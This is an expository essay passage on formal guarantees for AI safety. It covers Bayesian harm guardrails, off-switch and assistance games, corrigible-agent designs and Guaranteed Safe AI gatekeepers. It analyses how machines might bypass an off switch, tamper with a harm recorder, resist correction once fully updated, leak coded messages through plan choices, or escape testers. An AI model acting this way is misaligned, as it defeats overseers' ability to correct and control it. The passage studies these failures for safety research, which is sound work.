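In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues leave out the mentor and try to calculate the danger directly. They consider a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct. Most of the theories could be wrong about a danger that the correct one predicts, so going with the majority isn't safe. If they always use the highest estimate of risk that any theory gives, they can't underestimate the risk. But some theories are absurd, and the highest estimate may come from the most absurd one.

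Suppose the cart's computer considers three theories about the floor, and the cart wants to speed up:

| Floor | Probability of the theory | Chance of a crash if the theory is true |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 90% | 1% |
| Wet | 9% | 30% |
| Oily | 1% | 90% |

The average chance of a crash is 4.5%, so a guardrail (a program that blocks risky actions) with a limit of 5% would let the cart speed up. Bengio and colleagues instead rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. With α = 0.05, this keeps "dry" and "wet" but drops "oily". The guardrail then uses the highest crash estimate among the remaining theories, 30%, and blocks the action.

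Their theorem specifies how small α has to be. If α is less than δ times the probability that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every action,

> the true probability of harm ≤ the highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

If the floor is oily and the starting probabilities are those in the table, a guarantee that holds with 90% probability needs an α below 0.001. That would keep "oily" on the list, and the estimate would be 90%. The theorem holds however the data arise, so the agent's own actions may influence them. But it assumes realizability, as Cohen and Hutter's does, so if the floor is covered in ball bearings and no theory mentions them, no choice of α helps.

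Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a simple game. An agent repeatedly chooses one of ten actions, and each episode lasts at most 25 steps. High rewards are good, but a reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the episode. The game imitates cases where profit conflicts with safety. The agent considers 1,024 theories about the rewards, all equally probable at the start.

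Over 10,000 episodes, the agent rarely died when α was close to zero, but it earned little because the guardrail blocked almost every action. When α was close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did slightly better or slightly worse than one that averages over the theories. With 1,024 equally probable theories, a 90% guarantee requires an α below about 0.0001, so the theorem does not cover the settings that made the agent useful. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution first among six open problems.

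A more awkward problem is how the agent learns what harm is. The theories "this signal means that harm has occurred" and "this signal means that somebody has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording works properly. If it fails, the evidence will favour the theory about records, and an agent that relied on that theory could break the recorder and then do harm freely. Bengio and colleagues propose keeping both theories on the list. If the theory about real harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the recorder.

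*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) cites the bound in proposing a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Such a system could serve as a guardrail by estimating the harm another AI's proposed action would do. The 2024 theorem shows what such an estimate could guarantee if the system could calculate the probabilities of its theories. In practice, a neural network would have to approximate them, and one open problem is preventing the other AI from finding and exploiting the network's errors.

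### Hypotheses that leave things out

Vanessa Kosoy's research programme has addressed both traps and realizability, though mostly in separate theorems. Her best-known result on traps, in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), concerns an agent that has no resets and may meet traps, but can occasionally delegate a decision to an advisor. As Plaut and colleagues describe the result, if the advisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one, the agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the advisor's own is mediocre. This is a stronger guarantee than matching the advisor, but Kosoy assumes that the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses are finite and that the true environment is among the hypotheses.

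That last assumption is especially doubtful when the world contains other learners. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, explain why using an example with two players, Alice and Bob. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class H and looks for a strategy that does well against everything in H. But that strategy may lie outside H, and if Bob uses it, Alice's assumption about him is false. Making H larger may not help, because learning to play well against a larger class can require a strategy outside that class too. More generally, a learner can list the true environment among its hypotheses only if it is more complex than the environment, which is impossible when the environment contains other learners as complex as itself.

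The rain forecaster discussed earlier avoided this problem because its guarantee compared it only with the best of ten other forecasters, and held in any weather. Kosoy and Pathak note that similar guarantees for agents whose actions change the world usually need an impossible amount of data. Kosoy instead lets each hypothesis describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified. This formalizes her 2021 argument that a theorem could rest on a few broad features of reality.

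Suppose the cart can take either of two corridors each morning. Under the true hypothesis, its chance of arriving on time is between 60% and 90% in corridor A, and between 70% and 75% in corridor B. Where the chance falls within each range depends on other carts, which the hypothesis doesn't describe. The theorem holds even if an adversary picks any value in the range each day. Somebody who knew the ranges but not the adversary's choices could guarantee a 70% chance by always taking corridor B. The learner doesn't know the ranges at first. Its regret measures how far it falls short of that 70%, so it never has to predict what the other carts will do.

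The standard is modest. If the other carts leave corridor A clear all year, a learner that stays in corridor B has no regret, even though it arrives late far more often than necessary. At least one hypothesis on the list must still be true, but a range such as "between 60% and 90%" is much easier to get right than a full description of every other cart.

Theorists call this kind of repeated choice a bandit problem, after slot machines. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy introduced a version with partial hypotheses and proved that, for a large class of such problems, an agent can keep its total regret from growing faster than √T, where T is the number of rounds. Over a million rounds, that is a thousand points times a constant. When the hypotheses are linear, the constant in that proof grows with the square of the number of dimensions needed to describe a hypothesis. *Regret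 Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) improved this so that the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, as it does in the classical theory.

Neither result gave an algorithm guaranteed to run in a reasonable time. In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak found one for a special case, in which the options and outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations connect them. They also proved that several slightly more general versions are NP-hard, so those probably have no fast algorithm. They call their result a small step towards what alignment would need.

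Partial hypotheses also help when other agents try to predict the learner. The tiling theorems had to assume that the environment responds only to an agent's actions, not to how its program works. Infra-Bayesianism, the broader theory behind Kosoy's bandits, is meant to work when that assumption fails. An infra-Bayesian agent averages over possibilities when there are grounds for giving them probabilities, and assumes the worst when there are none. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Its worst-case regret was lower than that of ordinary learners in a test where part of the environment had no meaningful probabilities. It also chose the best strategy in Newcomb's problem, where a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects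 the agent to leave a visible thousand behind.

So far the agent handles only problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next, and the robust bandit theorems have the same restriction. Both corridors are available again every morning, whatever the cart did the day before, so the cart cannot fall into a trap. Kosoy's 2019 theorem allows traps, but it requires a finite list of complete hypotheses and an advisor who already knows how to avoid the traps.

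## Machines proved to defer to people

Most of those learners maximize a reward that somebody has to define, and a learner that succeeds at a badly chosen reward can do a lot of harm. The computer scientist Stuart Russell would leave the reward undefined. He wants machines to serve people's actual preferences, which nobody has managed to write down, and to learn what they are along the way. His phrase for this aim is "provably beneficial" AI. The design follows three principles, which *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) sets out:

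- The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
- The machine is initially uncertain what those preferences are.
- Its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

A theorem about such a machine can be about whether it benefits people by their own standards, so it comes closer to implying a good outcome than the theorems about kernels and aircraft, which were about memory and turns.

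*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned the idea into a two-player game, now usually called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter θ representing the person's preferences. The person knows θ, but the robot has only a probability for each possible θ. The robot's aim is to satisfy the person's desires, so if it sees the person drink coffee every morning, it should learn to bring them coffee, not to want some itself.

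In one of their examples, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, staples are worth slightly more. A person working alone would make two staples, but a robot that took this at face value would make 90 staples, worth 45.9, even though 50 of each would be worth 50. The person should instead make one of each, which is worth 0.02 less than two staples but shows the robot that both matter. This works only if the robot understands that the choice is meant to teach it, so the best outcome requires each player to know how the other will interpret the choice.

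### Letting the person decide

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist shutdown, because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked whether uncertainty about the goal removes that reason. Their machine is considering a single action, which is worth U to the person. It doesn't know U, and it has three options:

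- act at once and bypass the off switch, which is worth U;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or press the switch.

The theorem is that if the person judges rightly, waiting is worth at least as much as either alternative. If U is positive, the person allows the action, and the result is U, the same as acting. If U is negative, the person presses the switch, and the result is 0, the same as switching off. Waiting therefore yields the larger of U and 0 in every case, and so on average

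> E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine thinks U could be positive and could be negative.

Suppose the cart could park in a convenient corner next to a door. It assigns a probability of 0.9 that the owner won't mind, which would make parking there worth +10. With probability 0.1 the door matters to the owner, perhaps because it is the fire exit, and parking is worth −20. Parking without asking is therefore worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the cart asks first, it parks only if the owner doesn't mind, so deferring is worth 9 on average. Nobody has to put fire exits in the specification as long as the owner recognises one when the cart asks, which makes deferring a promising answer to the problem of specification adequacy.

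But owners make mistakes. If the owner gives the wrong answer with probability q in either case, deferring is worth

> 0.9 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.1 × 20 × q = 9 − 11q.

This beats acting only while q is below 2/11, or about 18%. Most of the loss comes from owners who forbid harmless parking (9q), and the rest from owners who overlook the fire exit (2q). Sometimes overruling a person is clearly right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

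The 18% limit shrinks as the cart becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that parking is fine, it will overrule an owner who errs more than about 2% of the time. A completely certain cart would defer only to an owner who never erred, and even then it would gain nothing by deferring. Designers could make the machine less certain than its evidence warrants, but then it would be worse at choosing which action to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

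The theorem also assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the game happens once. Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that small changes to these assumptions can produce a machine that doesn't accept correction. In the parking example, asking a perfect owner gains 2 points over acting, so if the interruption carries a 3-point penalty, the cart parks without asking. Freedman and Gleave think the deference that remains may still protect people from the worst outcomes. The example partly supports this. If the bad case were worth −2,000 instead of −20, parking without asking would be worth −191, and the cart wouldn't do it however large the penalty for asking. But this relies on the cart giving the bad case a realistic probability.

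### A plus instead of a minus

The proof uses U both for what the machine tries to maximize and for what the person judges by. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a case where a programming error makes the two differ. In the example, θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50, while a safe action is always worth 1. The person recommends an action and the machine decides. There is a 10% chance that somebody has typed a plus instead of the minus, in which case the machine calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54.

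The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and treats the person's advice as evidence, as it should under the theory. But no evidence can change its decision, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. In 5% of games the machine is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. These losses average 2.5 points per game across all games, which is more than the person can win in any single game. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty machine calculates an expected payoff of at least 2 for carrying on and 0 for stopping.

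Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage. This is the realizability requirement again, that the machine's list of possible preferences must include the real ones. The machine can also misunderstand what people do. Researchers had proposed that a machine follow orders for a while, check how well its model predicts them, and act on its own judgement only if the predictions are good. But if it mistakenly treats "shut down" and some harmful action as the same action, it predicts the person's orders perfectly, passes the check, and then takes the harmful action whenever it should shut down.

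One remedy is to hard-code the machine to obey the switch. This works in Carey's game, and the person can then expect 0.9 points. But if there is a way around the point where the switch operates, the faulty machine takes it. Engineers could also reward the machine for shutting down with as much as it expected to get by continuing. The problem then returns if avoiding the switch gives the machine even a slight advantage, such as being able to use the switch's parts for something else.

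Carey would prefer a small shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the system is full of errors. Verified software like seL4 suggests that people could build such a module. The harder part is designing a machine that has no incentive to remove the module, whatever else is wrong with its goals.

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* replies to Carey that every method can fail if people implement it wrongly. That is true, but an off switch exists for when people have implemented something else wrongly. Later work hasn't removed the assumption. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), both players still know the distribution that the person's goals come from.

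### Nothing left to learn

Even a machine with no bugs may stop deferring. It defers because the person knows something about the goal that it doesn't, but it learns more by watching people. Once it has learned all it can, it learns nothing new from an order to stop and has no more reason to obey. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. A machine that foresees what it will learn may stop deferring even earlier, because it may prefer to stay on, finish learning and then act.

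Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. In their model, the machine can learn about U only from the person's decision. A machine with other sources may disable the switch, consult those sources, and decide for itself. Suppose the owner errs 10% of the time, so deferring is worth 7.9. If the cart can work out the right answer from old camera footage 95% of the time, bypassing the owner is worth 8.45. The cart defers only while the owner is the best available source on what the owner wants. For this reason, *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes deference as "hostage to the information architecture".

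One defence of this conditional obedience is that a good assistant should behave this way. If a machine really knows what people want, an order to stop is a mistake, like the toddler pressing the red button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate in which Smitha Milli and colleagues argued that conditional obedience is desirable, while Carey argued that it is a flaw.

The answer depends on whether the machine has learned the right preferences or only the best match on its list. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post about the dispute between MIRI and Russell's research centre, describes a hypothetical AI that intends to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. It would take advice about the colour, but if people begged it to stop making paperclips, it could at most conclude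 that it had picked the wrong colour.

Defenders can answer that designers should give the machine a much broader range of possible preferences, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues stress that its uncertainty has to be accurate. But nobody knows how to write down a range that certainly includes what people want and from which a machine would learn it, and someone who could would hardly need the off switch. Including doubts that no evidence could resolve doesn't help either, because the machine would just act on the average of the remaining possibilities. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes the related objection that an AI may not be certain to learn our actual preferences even if it values learning, and adds that it may not value learning.

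*The Veto Variable* conjectures that real AI systems will mostly treat their goals as settled, so the theorem wouldn't apply to them. It also describes Paul Christiano's rival view that training could make deference stable by rewarding it and penalizing systems for avoiding shutdown. If Christiano is right, machines may defer because of how their training generalizes, not because of a theorem about uncertainty.

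### When each side knows half

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which kind of code it has for the job. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

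| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person refuses on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agrees on version 2.0, where it is worth +2. The average result is 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. So even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same thing, under the best policy the machine sometimes bypasses the off switch.

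If the assistant can tell the person which kind of code it has, the person can make every decision correctly and the average rises to 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that a machine that can communicate everything it has observed can always defer without loss. But if the person learns more without learning everything, the machine may defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the assistant always asks when the person sees only the first digit of the version number. When the person sees the full number, the best policy is for the assistant to run one kind of code without asking. An advanced AI would realistically see far more than its owner and be unable to explain it all.

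In each case the machine avoids deferring only when this is better for the person, so one could argue that these failures to defer don't matter. Garber and colleagues, who include Russell, respond that the payoffs may only approximate what the person cares about. If so, a machine that bypasses the switch to gain 3/4 of a point may be sacrificing something the table leaves out.

A machine with several owners has another problem, because the owners may want different things. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, point out that impossibility theorems about voting then apply, and that people may misrepresent their preferences to get their way. If the cart adds up what parking is worth to everybody, a worker who mildly dislikes it has a reason to act as though they strongly dislike it.

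### Obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, doesn't rely on the machine's uncertainty at all. A corrigible agent is one that accepts correction, including shutdown. Nayebi gives the agent five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid irreversible effects.
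5. Do the task.

The agent maximizes a weighted sum of its scores on these goals, with weights chosen so that the first four take priority over the task. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task score lies between −1 and 1. Acting without approval changes the first score from +1 to −1, which lowers the sum by 20. The agent could gain at most 12 from lying, 5 from irreversible effects and 2 from the task, or 19 in total, so it always waits for approval.

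This agent would defer to the owner of the cart even if the owner's answers were no better than coin tosses. Deferring would then be worth 3.5 and acting 7, but the agent puts approval first. Learning more doesn't weaken its obedience either, which avoids the problem of fully updated deference. Its obedience doesn't depend on uncertainty about preferences, a feature that *The Oversight Game* (2025) highlights in its account of Nayebi's work. The drawback is that the agent needs permission for everything it does.

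Nayebi also allows for errors. If the agent's planning falls short of the best by at most ε₁, and its learned goals are never wrong by more than ε₂, the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most

> C × (ε₁ + 4ε₂),

where C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, and a minimum penalty of 0.5 for an irreversible step, C is 3.2. If both errors are 0.002, the bound is 3.2%.

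The word "never" makes this assumption very strong. Nayebi's abstract describes goals learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem requires the error to be small in every possible situation. Suppose the learned goals are perfect in 999,999 situations out of a million and wrong by 30 in the last one. The mean-squared error is only 0.0009, but an error of 30 is enough to make acting without approval look best. An agent that searches for the highest score is also especially likely to find such a mistake. Nayebi regards the rest as the ordinary machine-learning problem of collecting good data and generalizing from it. But in an open environment, nobody knows how to bound the error in unseen situations.

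A second theorem covers agents that act repeatedly and create other agents, but its conditions are much harder to meet. It discounts the future by a factor γ per step and requires the gaps between the weights to exceed a quantity that grows with γ and with the weights. It follows from the 2025 definitions that no choice of weights can satisfy this unless γ is below 1/9. The agent must therefore value the next step less than a ninth as much as the present one. The bound on failure also multiplies the errors by a factor that exceeds 387 million for ten steps. The theorem guarantees benefit to people only if every step earns the highest possible task score and there are no errors.

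Other researchers have proposed related designs. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) finds that a machine can't reliably learn layered priorities like these as a single score from people's choices, even if the people are fully rational, and also proposes a strict ranking. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proves that any goal of a certain basic kind can be changed to make it corrigible. People could then correct a bad goal, provided they noticed it was bad. The February 2026 version of Nayebi's paper adds a penalty for changing the five goals themselves.

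For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the outcome is beneficial on average, apart from a small allowance for errors. The proof needs two further assumptions, which he calls Caution and Vigilance. Caution means that switching the agent off does no harm on average. Vigilance means that the person refuses any action that, given what they can observe, would on average be worse than stopping. The result then follows almost immediately, because the agent always asks and the person refuses anything harmful. Nayebi also proves that without these assumptions, a corrigible agent can do harm on average, and an agent that isn't corrigible can do good.

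Vigilance requires the person to have an accurate picture of the world. The OpenAI testers whose agents escaped through the package registry didn't have one. If the agents had needed approval for each request, a supervisor who knew no more than the testers would probably have given it. The agents could also have met the third goal, which forbids false statements but doesn't require the agent to mention what the registry can do.

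## Guaranteed Safe AI and the world model it needs

A supervisor can reliably refuse harmful actions only by knowing what each action would do. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to write that knowledge down in mathematics and check an AI's plans against it. Seventeen researchers signed the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, who had been working towards guarantees by different routes. They call an AI system "guaranteed safe" if it comes with a guarantee built from three parts:

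- a world model, their term for an environment model, which describes how the system's outputs affect the world;
- a safety specification, which defines mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model, in a form other people can check.

The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens in the model, or that the probability of harm stays below some limit. The definition also allows weaker guarantees, such as an estimate that would become correct if the computer ran for long enough.

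Without a world model, a proof can only connect a system's inputs with its outputs, as the Reluplex proofs about aircraft networks did.

### How rigorous each part can be

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. These are some of the grades:

| Part | Lowest | Intermediate | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 0: none, so the assumptions are implicit in the training data | 1: a trained simulator nobody can read; 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited; 4: models proved consistent with the laws of physics | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world |
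| Specification (0–7) | 0: none | 2: plain language that an AI interprets; 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 0: no guarantee | 1: ad hoc tests; 4: automated search for failures | 9: a proved limit on the probability of failure; 10: the same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

Much current practice is near the bottom. When a company instructs a language model in plain English to be harmless, its specification is at level 2, because the meaning of "harmless" depends on a neural network nobody fully understands. Dalrymple and colleagues think a strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above.

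No system can reach the top of every scale at once. Level 5 of the world-model scale suits only properties that hold in every environment, so it can't be combined with a specification that requires a good outcome. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest mixing levels within one system, such as a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it. The combined model is only as trustworthy as the parts the proof relies on. For example, a level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator establishes only what happens in the simulator.

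### One request at the gatekeeper

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) calls a system that applies such checks a gatekeeper. The gatekeeper sits between the world and a capable AI that people do not need to trust.

Suppose an AI schedules the charging of electric cars on one street, where the substation can supply 500 kilowatts. The world model assumes that the homes will draw between 150 and 300 kilowatts over the next half-hour, and assumes nothing about where in that range. The specification is that total demand never exceeds 500. A request then goes through these steps:

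1. Engineers write the model and the specification in advance, with help from AI, and human experts audit both.
2. The AI proposes to give the cars 180 kilowatts for the next half-hour.
3. The AI also supplies a proof that this is safe. The homes draw at most 300 kilowatts, and 300 + 180 = 480, which is below 500.
4. A small checking program confirms the proof, and the gatekeeper passes the plan to the chargers.
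5. While the plan runs, a monitor compares the homes' demand with the model. If they draw 310 kilowatts, the model is wrong, and a simple backup controller takes over and stops the charging.

If the AI had proposed 220 kilowatts, it could not have supplied a valid proof, because 300 + 220 = 520. The gatekeeper would have rejected the plan, and the backup would have stayed in control. The gatekeeper would also reject a safe plan if the AI failed to find a proof.

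The monitor works here because the plan left spare capacity. When the homes draw 310 kilowatts, the total is only 490, so the backup can act before the substation overloads. If the homes' demand jumped from 290 to 340 within a second, the substation would overload before the backup could act.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, who helped coordinate the 2024 paper, describes a way to make such proofs easier. The gatekeeper only has to prove, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still rescue the system, not that the clever controller will always be safe. The backup itself still needs a proof. The cart's braking rule works like this, with the brakes as the backup.

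A hostile AI might also use its choice among safe plans to send a coded message to somebody outside, for example by varying the power to each charger by a fraction of a watt. To prevent this, Ammann would require a further proof that the plan is the only one that meets the criteria. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit of information per request. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening* (2026), a podcast interview, Dalrymple gives the example of designing a protective mask. The request would specify a certain cost, weight and efficiency, then the smoothest possible shape, then the most even curvature, and so on through about 50 tiebreakers until one design is left. He estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5% to 12% of GDP.

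### What a bound on harm looks like

The proof about the street treats the range of 150 to 300 kilowatts as certain, which it isn't. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for allowing for this. Suppose a plan provably meets its specification in the model for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the plan meets the specification in reality with probability at least

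> (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the homes go outside the range in at most one half-hour in 10,000, the formula gives at least 99.5% over a day, which has 48 half-hours, but only 17% over a year. To guarantee 99% over a year, ε would have to be about one in 1.7 million, or one bad half-hour per century. Nobody has a century of records for a street full of electric cars. Engineers could pool the records of a thousand streets, but only by assuming that the streets are alike.

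Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest approving an AI only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or hand over to the backup. Shorter periods make the proofs easier and let people correct the model between approvals. But if ε stays the same, 365 one-day approvals carry as much risk as one year-long approval.

A limit on harm also needs a baseline, because the street might overload even if no car were charging. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's document, Ammann suggests limiting the probability of a harmful outcome relative to its probability if the AI did nothing, so that the limit covers only the risk the AI adds.

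A proof can supply the 480 kilowatts and the 17%, but ε has to come from measurements of real streets. Bengio and colleagues' harm bound offers one cautious way to handle such numbers by using the most pessimistic plausible theory, but it holds only if a true theory is among those considered.

### Whether the problem has only moved

Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects to this arrangement in *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world, so "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and working out why it would or wouldn't happen.

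Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because a regulator who reads the model of the street can ask where the figure of 300 kilowatts came from, whereas a neural network that has learned to behave well in tests has no comparable figure to question. But explicit assumptions can still be false, so Dalrymple and colleagues are conceding Hatfield-Dodds's main point.

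They reply more boldly to the suggestion that the world is too complex to model. They argue that the most worrying AI systems are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world that well, an adequate world model must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because an AI trying to do harm needs to predict only how its chosen plan will go, while a gatekeeper's model has to cover every harmful effect of every plan it approves. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit.

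Ammann's more useful answer is that a model doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is accurate. "The temperature will stay below 50 degrees" can be true even if nobody knows what the temperature will be. A proof needs a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do and perhaps more. This also reduces the need for data about starting conditions, which Andrew Dickson had thought would have to be nearly complete. The same method can cover people if the model includes a range of things they might do and the proof covers them all.

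She also points out that a model can leave out a lot of detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot entirely in simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest thing to model, so the researchers replaced it with three extra springs, and the robot still beats most people. But Ammann notes that nobody has certified how far the springs differ from real rubber. The robot is evidence that a crude model can be good enough to win at table tennis, but a safety proof would also need a limit on the model's error.

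The disagreement is then about whether a given domain has a model with bounds wide enough to be true but narrow enough to be useful. For the street, a range of 150 to 300 kilowatts may be both. A range of 0 to 600 kilowatts is more likely to be true, but under that model the substation might overload even with no cars charging, so the gatekeeper could not approve anything.

Where a suitable model exists, a proof can add to threat modelling by covering every combination of events. Suppose the threat modellers have listed everything that can happen to each of 10,000 chargers. They can't check all the combinations themselves, but a proof can cover them. They still have to make the list first, and Hatfield-Dodds is right that most of the safety comes from making it.

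The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, told Dalrymple that he too had never seen how this did more than move his uncertainty from one place to another. Dalrymple answered that science has done well for centuries by looking for short theories. A processor design may have billions of parts, and a proof about it may be too long for anyone to read, but both can rest on laws that people can read. He added that a world model is not a simulator. Nobody can predict the weather 15 years ahead, yet a good model might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. Auditing all the science involved would take thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists, with help from AI.

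That argument is strongest for physics. Short laws don't determine what is currently inside a human cell, and Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't be enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to people.

### A virus that can't get in

Hatfield-Dodds therefore uses biology as his example. He says that requiring a DNA synthesiser to prove its products safe for humans would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He says that about 40% of human RNA is unknown, and that a proof would also involve quantum chemistry.

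Ammann replies that, to show that a virus won't infect people, one only has to model a patch of cell membrane about 100 nanometres in radius, not a whole body. The model covers how each protein the virus can make interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells. If no viral protein can get the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect anyone.

This kind of bound seemed to be missing when the question was what a synthesiser should prove. It replaces 36 trillion cells with a long list of pairs, and it would cover new viruses as well as known ones. Ammann acknowledges that this cautious bound would forbid some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells to work, and that the analysis is too hard for present methods.

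Even a perfect version would leave gaps in the specification, though. Ordinary bacteria given DNA for making a poison can kill people without any virus entering a cell, and a virus that attacks only wheat could cause a famine. The DNA gatekeeper that Dalrymple and colleagues give as an example is meant to reject sequences for toxic chemicals as well as pathogens, so it would need more than a test of cell entry.

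Dalrymple himself now suggests a different use of proof against biological threats: verifying that an automated factory makes only protective masks, rather than that a genetic sequence is harmless. The factory's machines are much easier to model than everything a sequence might do, and if the proof holds, the factory can't start producing drones. This approach doesn't stop anyone from making a virus, but the masks might help people survive one.

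### A power grid and a general assistant

Ammann says the method suits fields that science already understands well and that aren't chaotic, such as managing electrical grids and supply chains. *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for research proposals from the British funding agency ARIA, turned this into criteria for choosing a domain. The domain's difficulties should come from "a lot of moving parts", not from unsolved science. Small differences in starting conditions shouldn't make predictions unreliable. People should already have some way of doing the job, however costly, to compare the new method against.

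A power grid does well on these tests. Engineers know the laws of electricity and can measure the cables. They can also predict how a crowd will behave better than how one person will. If each of 10,000 households has a 5% chance of running its kettle at a given moment, about 500 kettles will be on. If the households decide independently, the chance that more than 600 will be on is a few in a million.

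But households don't always decide independently. At half-time in a big football match, many people put the kettle on together. British grid operators plan for this, so a good model would include it. An attacker who took over thousands of chargers and switched them all on at once would be harder to include, because the attacker could choose whatever pattern the model gives almost no probability. Engineers could respond by proving that nobody can take over the chargers. That is a theorem about software, which is easier to prove than one about how attackers behave.

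The specification is also fairly manageable. A system could satisfy "never overload the substation" by never charging a car, so the operator has to add a requirement about service. Even then, somebody may miss a hospital appointment because of a flat battery. But people broadly agree on what a blackout is and that it is bad, and a grid operator could reasonably accept a certificate that covers only blackouts.

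This approach fails almost immediately for a general assistant. Suppose the specification is that nobody comes to harm because of the assistant's advice, and the world model contains one reader. If the model allows the reader to do anything, almost any useful reply leads to harm in some case, even a recipe, because it involves a knife. The gatekeeper would have to refuse nearly everything. To approve more, it needs a narrower model of the reader. In the painkiller example, a model that excluded the patient who had already taken the maximum dose would be false, but if the model included both patients, the gatekeeper would have to block the advice that helps the other one.

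Dalrymple and colleagues raise a similar difficulty with ensuring that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. They consider requiring only that it never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. Ammann agrees that the approach isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. She hopes instead that people will build many narrow applications that together cover many uses.

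The narrow models may not stay separate. Dalrymple's 2024 document mentions that a lockdown changes the demand for electricity. A model of the grid therefore depends on a model of the epidemic, which in turn depends on what millions of people decide to do. A grid operator can allow for that by assuming a wide range of demand, but as more of the economy runs on certified plans, the models have to cover more of the world.

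### The premises, supplied

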